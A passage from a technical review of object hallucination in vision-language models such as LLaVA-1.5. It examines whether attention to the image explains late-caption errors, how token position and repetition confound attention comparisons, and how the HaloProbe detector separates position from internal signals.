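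| Accumulated text | The model relies more and more on what it has already written | Different earlier text of the same length would change the risk |
| Falling attention | The image has less influence on later words | Keeping image attention constant would reduce late errors, even with the same earlier text |
| Harder objects | The model leaves small or obscure objects until last | The same object would be just as risky if the model named it first |
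| Exhaustion | The model has named everything it recognises but keeps writing | At the same token position, images with fewer recognisable objects would have more errors |
| Annotation gaps | Small real objects are missing from the reference list | A complete list would flatten the curve |

The curve isn't enough to test these predictions because it gives only an average rate at each position. Earlier text, attention and the kind of object all change together with position, and the average hides differences between images.

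The text a model has already generated could lead to later hallucinations in two ways. In the snowball hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues favour, earlier mistakes cause later ones, whereas in the context hypothesis accurate text can mislead the model too. A higher rate of hallucination among late mentions in captions with an early error than in those without one wouldn't establish a snowball, because an image that caused one mistake is probably more difficult than average and likely to cause another.

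Exhaustion is easy to confuse with the difficulty of small objects. If small objects are the problem, the model tries to name something in the image and gets it wrong. Under exhaustion, there may be nothing left to name, and the model adds objects that usually appear in such scenes. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation* suggests why a model might keep writing. LLaVA-1.5 tends to open with "This image features" and continue in a later paragraph with "In addition to". It learned this pattern in training and may complete it however little the image contains.

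If exhaustion is the cause, hallucinations should also appear earlier in captions of sparse images. The selection argument depends on cluttered images producing more hallucinations throughout the caption. Both could be true of different captions, and a curve averaged over all of them would not separate the two effects.

When Chen and colleagues asked for the least obvious objects first, hallucinations moved towards the start of the caption, as expected if difficult objects cause them. But LLaVA-1.5 sometimes answers "no" when asked directly whether an object from its own caption is in the image, which poor recognition alone doesn't easily explain.

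## Comparisons of attention that do not control for position

Since error curves can't identify the cause of late hallucinations, many researchers have looked for it inside the model. They record an internal signal each time the model writes an object word, then compare the signal's average for correct and hallucinated objects. The gaps are often large and recur across models. But most of these signals change with position, so part of each gap may be a difference between early and late words.

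### The summed visual attention ratio

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report one of the most detailed measurements in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 MSCOCO images with greedy decoding, and labelled 4,397 object words as real and 1,842 as hallucinated. They probably counted each object once, because the total is about three object words per image, close to the number of distinct object categories in Lee's captions from the same model.

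For every object word, they added up the weights that one attention head placed on all the image tokens. They call this sum the visual attention ratio (VAR), and it lies between 0 and 1. They then averaged it over the $H$ heads in each layer and summed the averages over layers 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR}_{5-18} = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) adds up the image's share of attention in each of 14 layers, so it ranges from 0 to 14. Dividing it by 14 gives the image's average share of attention in those layers.

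Jiang and colleagues chose the layers using the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate state into the word it would produce if processing stopped there. In layers 19 to 26, the image tokens turned into words that matched the corresponding parts of the picture. In layers 5 to 18 they mostly didn't, although the model was already drawing on the image for object words. They suggest that the model gathers visual information in the earlier layers and interprets it in the later ones, so it has a poor basis for interpretation if it gathers too little for a word.

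Real objects had an average SVAR of 1.70, compared with 1.25 for hallucinated objects. SVAR was also higher for real objects in three other models. The last two columns of the table show each SVAR divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | SVAR, real | SVAR, hallucinated | Image share, real | Image share, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 12.1% | 8.9% |
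| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 18.8% | 13.9% |

Chance can't explain these gaps. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, large enough to make SVAR useful as a detector. Two findings beyond the correlation also support the causal reading. The gap appears in layers that a separate analysis had linked to gathering visual information, and raising image attention in those layers lowered the CHAIR scores, though that result needs a check on caption length.

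However, the tests compare unadjusted averages. Jiang and colleagues plot the positions of real and hallucinated objects in their supplement but don't adjust the attention scores for position.

### Attention over the course of a caption

Other studies track how attention changes as the text grows. In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 3,000 captions with LLaVA-1.5 for images from DOCCI, a dataset with long human descriptions. As the captions got longer, the share of attention on image tokens fell sharply and the share on text rose correspondingly. They argue that this decline in attention to the image could lead to hallucination.

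In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) focus more on the level of attention than on its decline. In LLaVA, the image supplies 576 tokens and the instruction only 21, yet the image tokens received little attention relative to their number. They compare the model's behaviour to automatic text completion.

They also report an effect they call text inertia. They removed the image, kept the caption up to a hallucinated object, and let the model continue. All three models they tested wrote the same hallucinated object in a substantial proportion of cases. The earlier text was evidently enough to produce the error in those cases, as the context hypothesis predicts.

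Liu and colleagues give the rate of text inertia only for hallucinated objects, not for correct ones. But a model without the image might well continue "A woman sits at a dining table with a" with "laptop" and be right. To connect text inertia with error, we would need to know that a model given only the text reproduces hallucinated objects more often than correct ones at the same position. Otherwise, the rate may only show that captions are predictable.

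Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, argued that attention weights from individual layers are a poor guide to what influences the output, because each layer mixes information between tokens before passing it to the next. They instead used relevancy maps, which trace each input token's contribution through the whole network, and calculated the image's share of the total relevancy.

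Fazli and colleagues found that, in InstructBLIP's descriptions of images from the AMBER benchmark, hallucinated words had a lower image share than correct ones, image share fell with position, and hallucinated words came later. The first finding might follow entirely from the other two. They plot image relevancy against position for both kinds of word, which would let them compare the two at matched positions, but they base their conclusion on the overall distributions.

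### Why the image's share falls mechanically

Added text dilutes the image's share of attention even when every token has the same score, and much faster when image tokens score lower. Let us call $e^{s_j}$, the exponential of a token's score, its raw weight. Suppose a head has 576 image tokens with a raw weight of 0.1, 60 prompt tokens with a raw weight of 1, and $t$ generated tokens with a raw weight of 1. The image's share is then

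$$A_{\text{image}}(t) = \frac{576 \times 0.1}{576 \times 0.1 + 60 + t} = \frac{57.6}{117.6+t}$$

| Generated tokens | Image share | Prompt share | Generated text's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| 50 | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| 100 | 26% | 28% | 46% |
| 200 | 18% | 19% | 63% |

The image's share of attention falls by more than half between the first row and the last, although every token's score stays the same. A plot of this head would look like evidence that the model increasingly neglects the image.

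Jung and colleagues argued that the growing number of text tokens couldn't explain the fall on its own, because there are so many more image tokens. The argument would hold if all tokens had similar raw weights, as in the first section's example, where the image's share fell only from 94% to 69%. But the fall depends on the image's total raw weight, which is 57.6 here, not on the number of image tokens. Liu and colleagues observed low attention per image token, and under that condition added text would dilute the image's share quickly.

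The SVAR figures also suggest that the number of image tokens is a poor predictor of how much attention the image receives. In the selected layers, MiniGPT-4's 32 image tokens received 19% of the attention when the model named a real object, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 received 12%.

Dilution alone would reduce the image's and the prompt's shares of attention in the same proportion, as in the table. If the model is shifting attention away from the image in particular, the image's share should fall faster than the prompt's. Jung and colleagues combine the prompt and the generated text into one category, so their curve can't distinguish between these possibilities. Liu and colleagues plot the instruction separately, but they use the plot to argue that image attention is low.

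Dilution could still cause hallucinations, because an image with 18% of the attention weight contributes less to the head's output than one with 45%, whatever the reason for the fall. The calculation therefore doesn't refute the attention-decay hypothesis, but it does show that a falling curve is not evidence of a change in how the model scores the image.

### What real heads do differently

Real heads depart from this example in several ways, and not all of them make the decline steeper.

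An attention sink is a token that attracts a great deal of weight without carrying much meaning. The marker at the start of the input is often a sink, although Liu and colleagues found little sign of this in the early layers of the three models they examined. If we add a sink with a raw weight of 300 to the example, the image's share falls only from 13% to 9% between 10 and 200 generated tokens, because the new text makes up a much smaller part of the total. A head that concentrates on the last few words would stop losing image attention once the caption was that long.

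Attention to the image also varies with the kind of word. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, words that don't name objects place very little attention on the image after the first layer or two, while object words place much more, at least in some layers. A curve averaged over all words will therefore fall if later sentences name fewer objects, even if attention from every object word stays the same.

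The attention that remains on the image may also shift away from relevant regions. In examples that Jung and colleagues examined, LLaVA-1.5 first attended to relevant parts of the picture and later attended more to unrelated patches, or to patches that attracted attention throughout. Jung and colleagues normalised attention within the image, so dilution by the text can't produce this change.

Position could still affect visual attention in another way, because words late in a caption may refer to less definite things. One caption, for a photograph of a skier, ends by saying that the skier's presence "adds a sense of adventure and excitement". It isn't clear which part of the picture a model should attend to when it generates "excitement". To show that visual attention deteriorates, a study would have to compare early and late words that refer to equally definite things.

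### What position could do to the SVAR gap

Dilution alone might account for most of the SVAR gap or very little of it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image was 74% as high for hallucinated objects as for real ones. Suppose a typical real object comes at token 30 and a typical hallucinated one at token 75 (both numbers are invented). The table compares two versions of the stylised head, with raw weights chosen to give each an image share close to the measured 12%.

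| Why the image's share is low | Share at token 30 | Share at token 75 | Second as a percentage of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens have a raw weight of only 0.02 | 11.3% | 7.9% | 69% |
| Image tokens have a raw weight of 0.1, but a sink has 300 | 12.9% | 11.7% | 91% |

The first version would more than explain the observed gap and the second would explain only about a third of it, even though attention is unrelated to accuracy in both. We can't determine from the average level of attention which version is closer to the truth.

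A rougher calculation covers every way position might affect attention. In Chen and colleagues' figures for the same model, the hallucinated object comes later in 83% of pairs. If positions are roughly normally distributed, hallucinated and real objects differ by about 1.4 standard deviations in position, compared with 0.9 in SVAR. Position could then explain the whole SVAR gap if the correlation between attention and position within each group was about −0.66, and half the gap if it was −0.33. Neither value would be extreme, because SVAR tends to fall as the text grows, but Jiang and colleagues don't report the correlation.

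Some conclusions hold without an adjustment for position. Among all the object words in a model's captions, those with low image attention in the chosen layers are more likely to be hallucinated. This prediction is sound even if attention has no effect on hallucination, because low attention may only indicate that a word came late in the caption.

A comparison of attention that doesn't control for position can't show that the model gave hallucinated objects less attention than it would have given correct ones at the same point in the caption, or that more attention would have prevented the errors. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared hallucinated and correct objects at equal positions, the hallucinated ones mostly received more attention.

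### Predictions with and without the image

The context hypothesis has a different kind of evidence in its favour. If it is right, removing the image should make less and less difference to what the model writes next. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, measured this difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each step, they calculated the probabilities of the next token once with the image, $p_m$, and once from the text alone, $p_u$. They then compared the two using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

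$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \parallel p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y) \log \frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the image makes no difference to the prediction, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

The first comparison used POPE, a set of questions about whether a particular object is in an image. The divergence averaged 1.20 for answers without a hallucination and 0.46 for answers with one. Token position is unlikely to explain the difference, because the answers are only yes or no. In this respect the comparison is better than the ones based on captions.

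But in most of its errors, LLaVA seems to have denied that a real object was present, and only occasionally to have claimed to see an absent one. Ren and colleagues also tested LLaVA's image encoder by itself on the questions that LLaVA had got wrong, and the accuracy, precision and recall they reported imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions. A low divergence on such questions is little evidence of why a model adds an absent object, such as a cup, to a caption.

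The same figures also weaken their claim that the visual information was available and that the language side of the model was at fault. They cited the encoder's 83% accuracy on these questions as evidence, but always answering "yes" would have scored about 82%. The encoder apparently recognised only about 15% of the absent objects as absent.

Ren and colleagues then measured the divergence by token position on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about 24 images. It fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth. Much of the fall came immediately after the first token. The divergence averaged 0.66 over the next six tokens and 0.47 over the six after that. The decline was uneven, with a rise from 0.53 at the second token to 0.97 at the third.

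They suggest that the unevenness may arise because many tokens don't name objects. After "dining", the word "table" is easy to predict with or without the image, so its divergence will be close to zero even if the image clearly shows a dining table. A different mix of words at each position could move the average up or down without any change in how much the model uses the image to name objects.

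Accurate text would also make the divergence fall. Both versions of the calculation include everything the model has written so far, and the model wrote that text with access to the image. Once a caption mentions a woman, a table and a laptop, the version without the image has a good deal of information about the scene. If it can predict the next object almost as well as the version with the image, the informative caption may be the reason.

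Ren and colleagues treat a low divergence as a sign of likely hallucination, but they didn't label hallucinations in this part of the study, so their figures can't show that errors became more common as the divergence fell. The figures also stop at the thirteenth token, which is usually still in the first sentence, where LLaVA-1.5 makes the fewest errors. The measurement supports the narrower claim that the image changes the model's next-word predictions less after the opening of a response.

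### Equal attention in later layers

Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 MSCOCO images, used CHAIR to label the objects it mentioned as real or hallucinated, and averaged image attention over layers 20 to 27, where it was strongest. They found that real and hallucinated objects received similar amounts, and concluded that insufficient attention doesn't cause object hallucination.

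These papers do not describe matching mentions by position, and position can hide a difference in attention as well as create one. The invented example in the first section has 95 correct and 5 hallucinated mentions early in the caption, and 70 correct and 30 hallucinated ones late. If the image attention of correct mentions falls from 0.30 early to 0.20 late, it averages about 0.26. Hallucinated mentions with the same attention at each position would average only about 0.21, because most of them are late. If they instead received about 0.04 more attention than correct mentions at each position, the two averages would be about equal, hiding the difference.

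If attention in layers 20 to 27 falls with position, equal averages imply that hallucinated objects receive more attention than correct ones at the same position. If it doesn't fall, the averages can be compared more or less directly. Wang and colleagues don't report whether it falls.

Their own explanation is based on what the model attends to. With the logit lens, they found that the most attended regions usually yielded the object's name when the object was real, but not when it was hallucinated. They then masked those regions and generated the caption again. About two-thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, and they attribute these errors to ambiguous visual evidence. They attribute the rest, which came back, to the influence of context. But a new caption may differ from the first word onwards, so some objects could have disappeared because the text before them had changed.

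The two studies looked at different layers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the SVAR gap in the same model. Wang and colleagues describe layers 3 to 19 as dominated by text. Jiang and colleagues' figures for layers 5 to 18 fit this description, since only 12% of attention there went to the image even for real objects. Wang and colleagues also appear to number the layers from 1 to 32, and Jiang and colleagues from 0 to 31. If so, layers 20 to 27 in Wang and colleagues' study are the same as layers 19 to 26 in Jiang and colleagues' study, where Jiang and colleagues think the model interprets the information it has gathered.

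Hallucinated objects may therefore receive less image attention while the model gathers visual information, but a normal amount while it interprets that information. An average over all 32 layers would probably show a smaller gap than SVAR does. A study could report a large gap, a small one or none, depending on the layers chosen, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of their stages are somewhat subjective.

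Wang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that SVAR includes layers in which the image isn't dominant, and that these add noise. But noise would normally shrink a gap, and the SVAR gap is large. If that gap is misleading, a systematic influence such as position is a more plausible cause. The prompts may also have contributed, because Jiang and colleagues asked for detail, while Wang and colleagues wrote only "Describe this image." If the first prompt produced longer captions, hallucinated objects could have appeared even later relative to real ones. Plotting the gap for every layer, with the same captions and matched positions, would show whether the two results conflict.

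## Comparisons of attention at the same token position

Zohrabi and colleagues tested whether token position explains the gap in image attention that Jiang and colleagues found between correct and hallucinated mentions in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used the same model and layers, and compared mentions at the same token position. At most positions, hallucinated mentions received at least as much image attention as correct ones, even though they received less on average overall.

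### How they measured attention

Zohrabi and colleagues drew 5,000 images at random from MSCOCO, had the model describe each one in detail, and labelled the object mentions with CHAIR. For each mention, they averaged the attention weights over every head in layers 5 to 18 and over the 20 image patches that received the most attention.

SVAR, in contrast, adds up the weights on all 576 image tokens. Two mentions could each have 10% of their attention on the top 20 patches, while one has another 4% on the rest of the image and the other only 1%. Their top-20 averages would be equal, but their total attention to the image would be 14% and 11%. Equal scores on the new measure therefore don't fully rule out a gap in SVAR. But the new measure did reproduce the gap in the overall averages, so the two probably give similar results in most cases.

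### Why the averages reverse

Image attention fell with position for both kinds of mention, and hallucinated mentions came later. These two facts are enough to reverse a comparison. Let $A$ be the image attention of a mention, $t$ its token position, and $y$ its label (correct or hallucinated). The overall average for each label is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\,\mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

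Here $\mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$ is the average attention at position $t$ for mentions with label $y$, and $p(t \mid y)$ is the share of those mentions that occur at that position. The average for correct mentions gives most of its weight to early positions, where attention is high, while the average for hallucinated mentions gives most of its weight to later ones.

An invented example with only two positions shows the effect:

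| | Attention, early | Attention, late | Share of mentions that are early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.27 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.17 | 30% | 0.215 |

The average is 0.27 for correct mentions (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.15) and 0.215 for hallucinated mentions (0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.17). Hallucinated mentions receive less attention overall, even though they receive more at both early and late positions. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

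One way to undo the reversal is to recalculate the hallucinated average as if those mentions had the same positions as the correct ones. With 80% of them early, the average would be 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.29, which is 0.02 above the correct average. The later positions of hallucinated mentions lower their average by 0.075, which is enough to reverse this difference.

### First and repeated mentions

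Comparing attention at the same token position controls for position but not for whether an object is being mentioned for the first time. LLaVA-1.5 attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again. It also repeats correct objects more often than hallucinated ones, so a larger share of hallucinated mentions are first mentions.

Lee's totals for the same model imply that nearly 40% of correct mentions and nearly 80% of hallucinated ones were first mentions. Suppose that at some position, attention to the image is 0.24 for first mentions and 0.16 for repeats, whether or not the object is real. With shares of 40% and 80%, correct mentions would average 0.19 and hallucinated ones 0.22. The shares at any one position will differ from these, since repeats are rare at the start of a caption, but repetition alone can make average attention to the image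 higher for hallucinated mentions than for correct ones.

When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at equal positions, the gap largely disappeared. The higher attention of hallucinated mentions in the first comparison therefore seems to have come mostly from repetition, and it is fairer to say that the two kinds of mention receive about the same attention in layers 5 to 18. In the abstract on the ICML 2026 conference page, they write that the attention trends "reverse", but the paper's own abstract has "reverse or disappear", which fits the results better.

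First mentions are also the better unit for studying what causes hallucinations. If a caption invents a cup and mentions it twice more, CHAIR counts three hallucinated mentions, but the model may have made only one mistake about the image. Low attention at the third mention can't explain why the model invented the cup. Since Jiang and colleagues probably counted each object once, the comparison of first mentions is the closest test of their claim. It suggests that most of their gap came from token position.

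### Early and late layers

Zohrabi and colleagues also looked at first mentions separately in the first ten and the last ten of the model's 32 layers. In the first ten, image attention fell quickly as the caption went on and was about the same for correct and hallucinated objects. In the last ten, it stayed fairly stable and was sometimes higher for hallucinated objects.

This helps interpret Wang and colleagues' finding that real and hallucinated objects received similar attention in the mid-to-late layers of the same model. Those layers partly overlap with the last ten. If attention there hardly changes with position, position can't have distorted the averages much. Repetition could still have distorted them if Wang and colleagues counted every mention. More of the hallucinated mentions are first mentions, which would tend to raise their average attention and could hide a small deficit.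 But Zohrabi and colleagues found no such deficit when they compared only first mentions, so the two studies agree reasonably well.

Zohrabi and colleagues suggest attention sinks as one explanation for why a model would attend to an image as much when it names an absent object as when it names a present one. A score based on the 20 most attended patches would be especially likely to include any sinks in the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that in some hallucinations the model attends to a region out of learned routine before it names an object, even if the preceding text has already determined the word. Under either explanation, the amount of attention is a poor measure of how much information the model took from the image.

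### A detector that separates position from internal signals

Attention can help detect hallucinations even when its average over heads is the same for correct and hallucinated mentions, because the average can hide differences between heads. Suppose one head has an image attention of 0.30 for correct mentions and 0.20 for hallucinated ones, and another has 0.10 for correct mentions and 0.20 for hallucinated ones. Both kinds of mention average 0.20 over the two heads, but either head on its own would help tell them apart.

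HaloProbe, the detector Zohrabi and colleagues' paper is named after, therefore uses data from each attention head separately. For each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, it takes the mean and entropy of the 20 largest image attention weights, where entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread among them. It records both at the step where the model generates the word and at the next step, giving 4,096 numbers. Three more inputs measure the model's confidence in its choice of word. The last three are the token position, the number of times the object is mentioned, and whether this is the first mention.

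Position and repetition are easy to learn from, and hallucinated mentions are rare, especially early in the caption. A neural network trained on such data may rely on these simple inputs and make poor use of the other 4,099. Zohrabi and colleagues try to prevent this by training two networks on different versions of the data.

For the main network, they balance the classes within each combination of position and repetition. If there are 95 correct and 5 hallucinated first mentions around an early position, they repeat the 5 in the training data until both kinds are equally common. Position and repetition then no longer predict the label, so the network has to learn from the internal signals. It still receives position and repetition as inputs, so it can learn, for example, that an attention of 0.15 is low early in a caption but normal late in one.

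The network's output, $f$, is the probability that a mention is correct in this artificially balanced data. Let $x_i$ be the internal signals and $x_e$ the external features, meaning position and repetition. Because the two classes are equally common for every value of $x_e$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{correct}, x_e)}{p(x_i \mid \text{hallucinated}, x_e)}$$

An $f$ of 0.4, for instance, means the internal signals are 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as likely to come from a hallucinated mention as from a correct one with the same position and repetition.

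The second network is much smaller, and its only inputs are position and the repetition count. Zohrabi and colleagues train it on the original data, where correct mentions are far more common. Its output, $g$, is the probability that a mention is correct before taking the internal signals into account.

The detector then combines the two:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid x_i, x_e) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

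For an early mention with $f = 0.4$ and $g = 0.9$, the result is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. The internal signals are slight evidence against the mention, but early mentions are so often correct that this one probably is too. For a late mention with the same $f$ but $g = 0.6$, the result is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.24), or 0.5.

With unlimited data, a single network trained on all the inputs and the original class frequencies would learn the same probability. The split adds no information, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how well networks learn from a limited, unbalanced sample.

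One input, the repetition count, may also depend on text that the model hasn't written yet. Zohrabi and colleagues supply it alongside a separate marker for first mentions. If the count only ran up to the current mention, a count of one would already identify a first mention and the marker would be redundant, so the count probably covers the whole caption. Such a count is fine for checking a finished caption. But a later repeat can't have influenced the model's choice of word, so any predictive value from later repeats doesn't show what caused the error.

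### How much the attention heads add

Zohrabi and colleagues tested which inputs matter by replacing groups of them with random noise and measuring the detector's AUROC. The AUROC is again the share of pairs, each with one correct and one hallucinated mention, that the detector ranks in the right order, so 50% is chance.

| Inputs available | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.0 | 93.5 |
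| All except attention | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| All except confidence | 89.7 | 92.9 |
| All except token position | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| All except repetition count | 88.8 | 92.7 |
| All except first-mention marker | 89.4 | 92.6 |
| Attention and confidence only | 88.1 | 92.1 |
| Position, repetition and first-mention marker only | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| None | 84.6 | 50.1 |

Accuracy is not very informative here because about 85% of the mentions are correct. A detector that labels every mention correct reaches 84.6% accuracy, as the last row shows.

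Attention improves the detector far more than any other input. Adding it to all the others raises the AUROC from 82.8% to 93.5%, even though they already include each mention's position. This is good evidence that attention in individual heads carries information that position doesn't, while the average over heads in layers 5 to 18 carries little.

The 92.1% for attention and confidence alone is harder to interpret. Image attention falls with position, more in some heads than in others, so a network given all 1,024 heads could probably estimate where in the caption a mention occurs. Part of its success might come from recovering the position that Zohrabi and colleagues had removed.

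A test set in which position doesn't predict the label avoids this problem. Zohrabi and colleagues balanced a test set by position, and the main network's AUROC on it was 87.7%, compared with 92.3% on the original distribution. This is still far above chance, but they describe the balancing as based on position, so repetition may account for some of the remaining performance.

Balanced training had a smaller effect. On the position-balanced test set, a network trained on the original data had almost the same AUROC (87.6%) as the one trained on balanced data, but lower accuracy (72.5% compared with 77.6%). The two networks ranked mentions about equally well, so the gain in accuracy probably came mainly from a change in the threshold separating correct from hallucinated mentions.

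Zohrabi and colleagues then chose cases in which position is misleading. They took hallucinated mentions from positions 10 to 30, where most mentions are correct, and correct mentions from positions 110 to 130, where hallucinations are much more common. The full detector averaged 62.3% accuracy on these cases, while a baseline trained in the ordinary way reached 52.7%, hardly better than guessing. The split between the two networks clearly helped, but 62.3% is far below 90%. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because $g$ favours the wrong answer for both groups by design.

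These results don't establish that the informative heads cause hallucinations, because half of the attention inputs come from the step after the model has written the word. A different pattern of attention at that step can't have caused the word, and may be a consequence of having written "cup" without a cup in view. Separating cause from consequence would require repeating the comparison with the earlier step alone.

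The importance of the inputs also changes when the detector is used to reduce hallucinations rather than detect them, with position and repetition mattering much more than attention. Averaged over three ways of reducing hallucinations, CHAIR_S was 19.4% with the full detector, 22.0% without the detailed attention inputs, and 36.1% without position and repetition. This may be because a detector that receives position as an input can flag late objects freely, and deleting them lowers CHAIR_S even if some were real. The comparison doesn't include recall, so we can't tell how many real objects each version removed.

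### Other evidence about individual heads

Jiang and colleagues had already noticed that averaging attention over heads hides differences between them. In examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the heads tended to attend to different objects when the model produced a hallucinated word, and their attention overlapped more when the word named a real object. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model mixes features of several objects into one that isn't there. Such differences between heads could leave the total amount of attention unchanged.

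*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) reports that the heads most associated with hallucination in the same model divide their attention between image and text more unevenly than other heads do. These heads also tend to stay closer to the attention patterns of the language model LLaVA was built from. Zhang (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, used a trained detector to find heads that appear to have a strong causal influence on hallucination, then modified the model's behaviour through them.

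An average over the 448 heads in layers 5 to 18 could easily miss a difference confined to a few heads. Suppose 20 heads give hallucinated mentions 0.10 less image attention and the rest show no difference. The average gap would be 20 × 0.10/448, or about 0.004, which is almost invisible on a graph. But a search through a thousand heads will also find some whose attention merely varies strongly with position, so the evidence for any one head is stronger if its difference persists between hallucinated and real mentions at the same position.

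### What position matching leaves unmatched

Mentions at the same token position can still come from different kinds of images. A hallucination at token 20 may come from a cluttered photograph, while a correct mention at that position comes from an ordinary one. If the model attends more to the image when the scene is cluttered, this difference can hide a real deficit in image attention during hallucinations.

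For example, suppose that at one position, correct mentions have an average attention of 0.25 in cluttered scenes and 0.15 in simple ones, and hallucinated mentions have 0.23 and 0.13. If 80% of the hallucinated mentions but 30% of the correct ones come from cluttered scenes, the overall average is 0.21 for hallucinated mentions and 0.18 for correct ones. Hallucinated mentions receive less attention in both kinds of scene but more on average, which is Simpson's paradox again, this time within a single position.

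Object difficulty is a similar problem. Objects mentioned late in a caption are often small, and a small object covers only a few patches. A correct mention of a spoon might have low average attention over the top 20 patches because most of those patches show something else. It might be better to compare mentions of the same category at similar positions, such as "spoon" in photographs with and without one. Matching on size can't fix the problem, because a hallucinated spoon has no size in the image.

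The small number of hallucinated mentions also limits these comparisons. They are rarest at early positions, where even 5,000 images may provide only a few per position. If attention varied between mentions with a standard deviation of 0.08, an average over 10 hallucinated mentions would have a standard error of 0.025, larger than the gap of 0.02 in the two-position example. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 64 mentions. Saying that hallucinated mentions receive more attention "at most positions" gives noisy positions the same weight as well-measured ones. Grouping positions into wide bands would reduce the noise, but some of the original confounding would return because hallucinated mentions would still tend to come later within each band.

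Labelling errors probably make hallucinated and correct mentions look more alike than they are. If 55% of the mentions labelled "hallucinated" here were accurate, in line with Feng and colleagues' check of CHAIR's flags, and attention for them resembled that for other correct mentions, the measured gap would be 45% of the true one. These errors couldn't reverse the gap, but they could help explain why it is so small among first mentions.

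These comparisons also have a selection problem that better matching wouldn't solve, because the data contain only objects that the model mentioned. If strong attention to the image sometimes stops the model from writing "cup" when there is no cup, those cases are missing from the data. The remaining hallucinations may be the ones that attention failed to prevent, so they could show normal attention even if attention prevents many others. To find out whether more attention would have helped, researchers have to change the attention and see what the model writes.

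### Replications and newer models

No one seems to have independently repeated the position-matched comparison yet, and Jiang and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. *Falsification logbook*, an entry in a reproducibility challenge for ICML 2026 papers, checks six of Zohrabi and colleagues' claims using only the tables, equations and figures in their paper. This can reveal inconsistencies, but not whether a new set of captions would produce the same curves.

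Chen and colleagues provide less direct support for the conclusion. Using first mentions in LLaVA-1.5-13B, they built a detector from token position alone, then added SVAR and a second score that measures attention to the caption so far. The detector hardly improved, as expected if total attention carries little information beyond position. This result extends the finding to a larger version of the same model.

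Comparisons that don't match positions remain common. Across eight models, *IKOD* (2025) reports that hallucinated mentions come 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than correct ones and have 0.1% to 9.7% lower average image attention. It presents this as evidence that accumulating text weakens the model's grounding in the image. Since image attention falls with position, the later positions alone could account for attention differences of this size.

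For newer models, the picture may be different. Zohrabi and colleagues tested their mitigation methods on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but their attention curves are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chen and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on other models. The table puts their results for SVAR beside the earlier ones for token position, again for random pairs of one hallucinated and one correct object:

| Model | Hallucinated object has lower SVAR (%) | Hallucinated object comes later (%) |
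|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.2 | 72.2 |

In the three older models, SVAR separates hallucinated objects from correct ones about as well as position does, so position could explain all of its success. In the three newer models, SVAR does 4 to 5 points better than position. If SVAR were related to accuracy only because it falls with position, it should do no better than position. Hallucinated objects in these models may therefore receive less image attention than correct ones at the same position, which would contradict the result for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The difference could also come from images or object sizes, and a position-matched comparison of first mentions in Qwen3-VL would be a good first test.

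## Hallucination detectors tested against token position

Researchers design detectors such as SVAR to measure how a model used the image. If a detector mostly measures how late a word comes in the caption, the word's position alone should predict hallucinations about as well as the detector does. Chen and colleagues at Princeton compared the two for seven detectors and six models. They then edited captions, images and prompts to find out what each detector's score depends on.

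### The seven detectors

All seven detectors compute a score for a word from the same pass in which the model writes it, with no extra training and no second model. Two of them need only the model's output probabilities, and Chen and colleagues call these "black box" methods:

- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is high when the model gave its chosen word a low probability.
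- Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens.

The other five are "white box" methods, which use the model's internal states:

- Internal Confidence (IC), from *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024), applies the logit lens to every image token in every layer and takes the highest probability found for the object's name.
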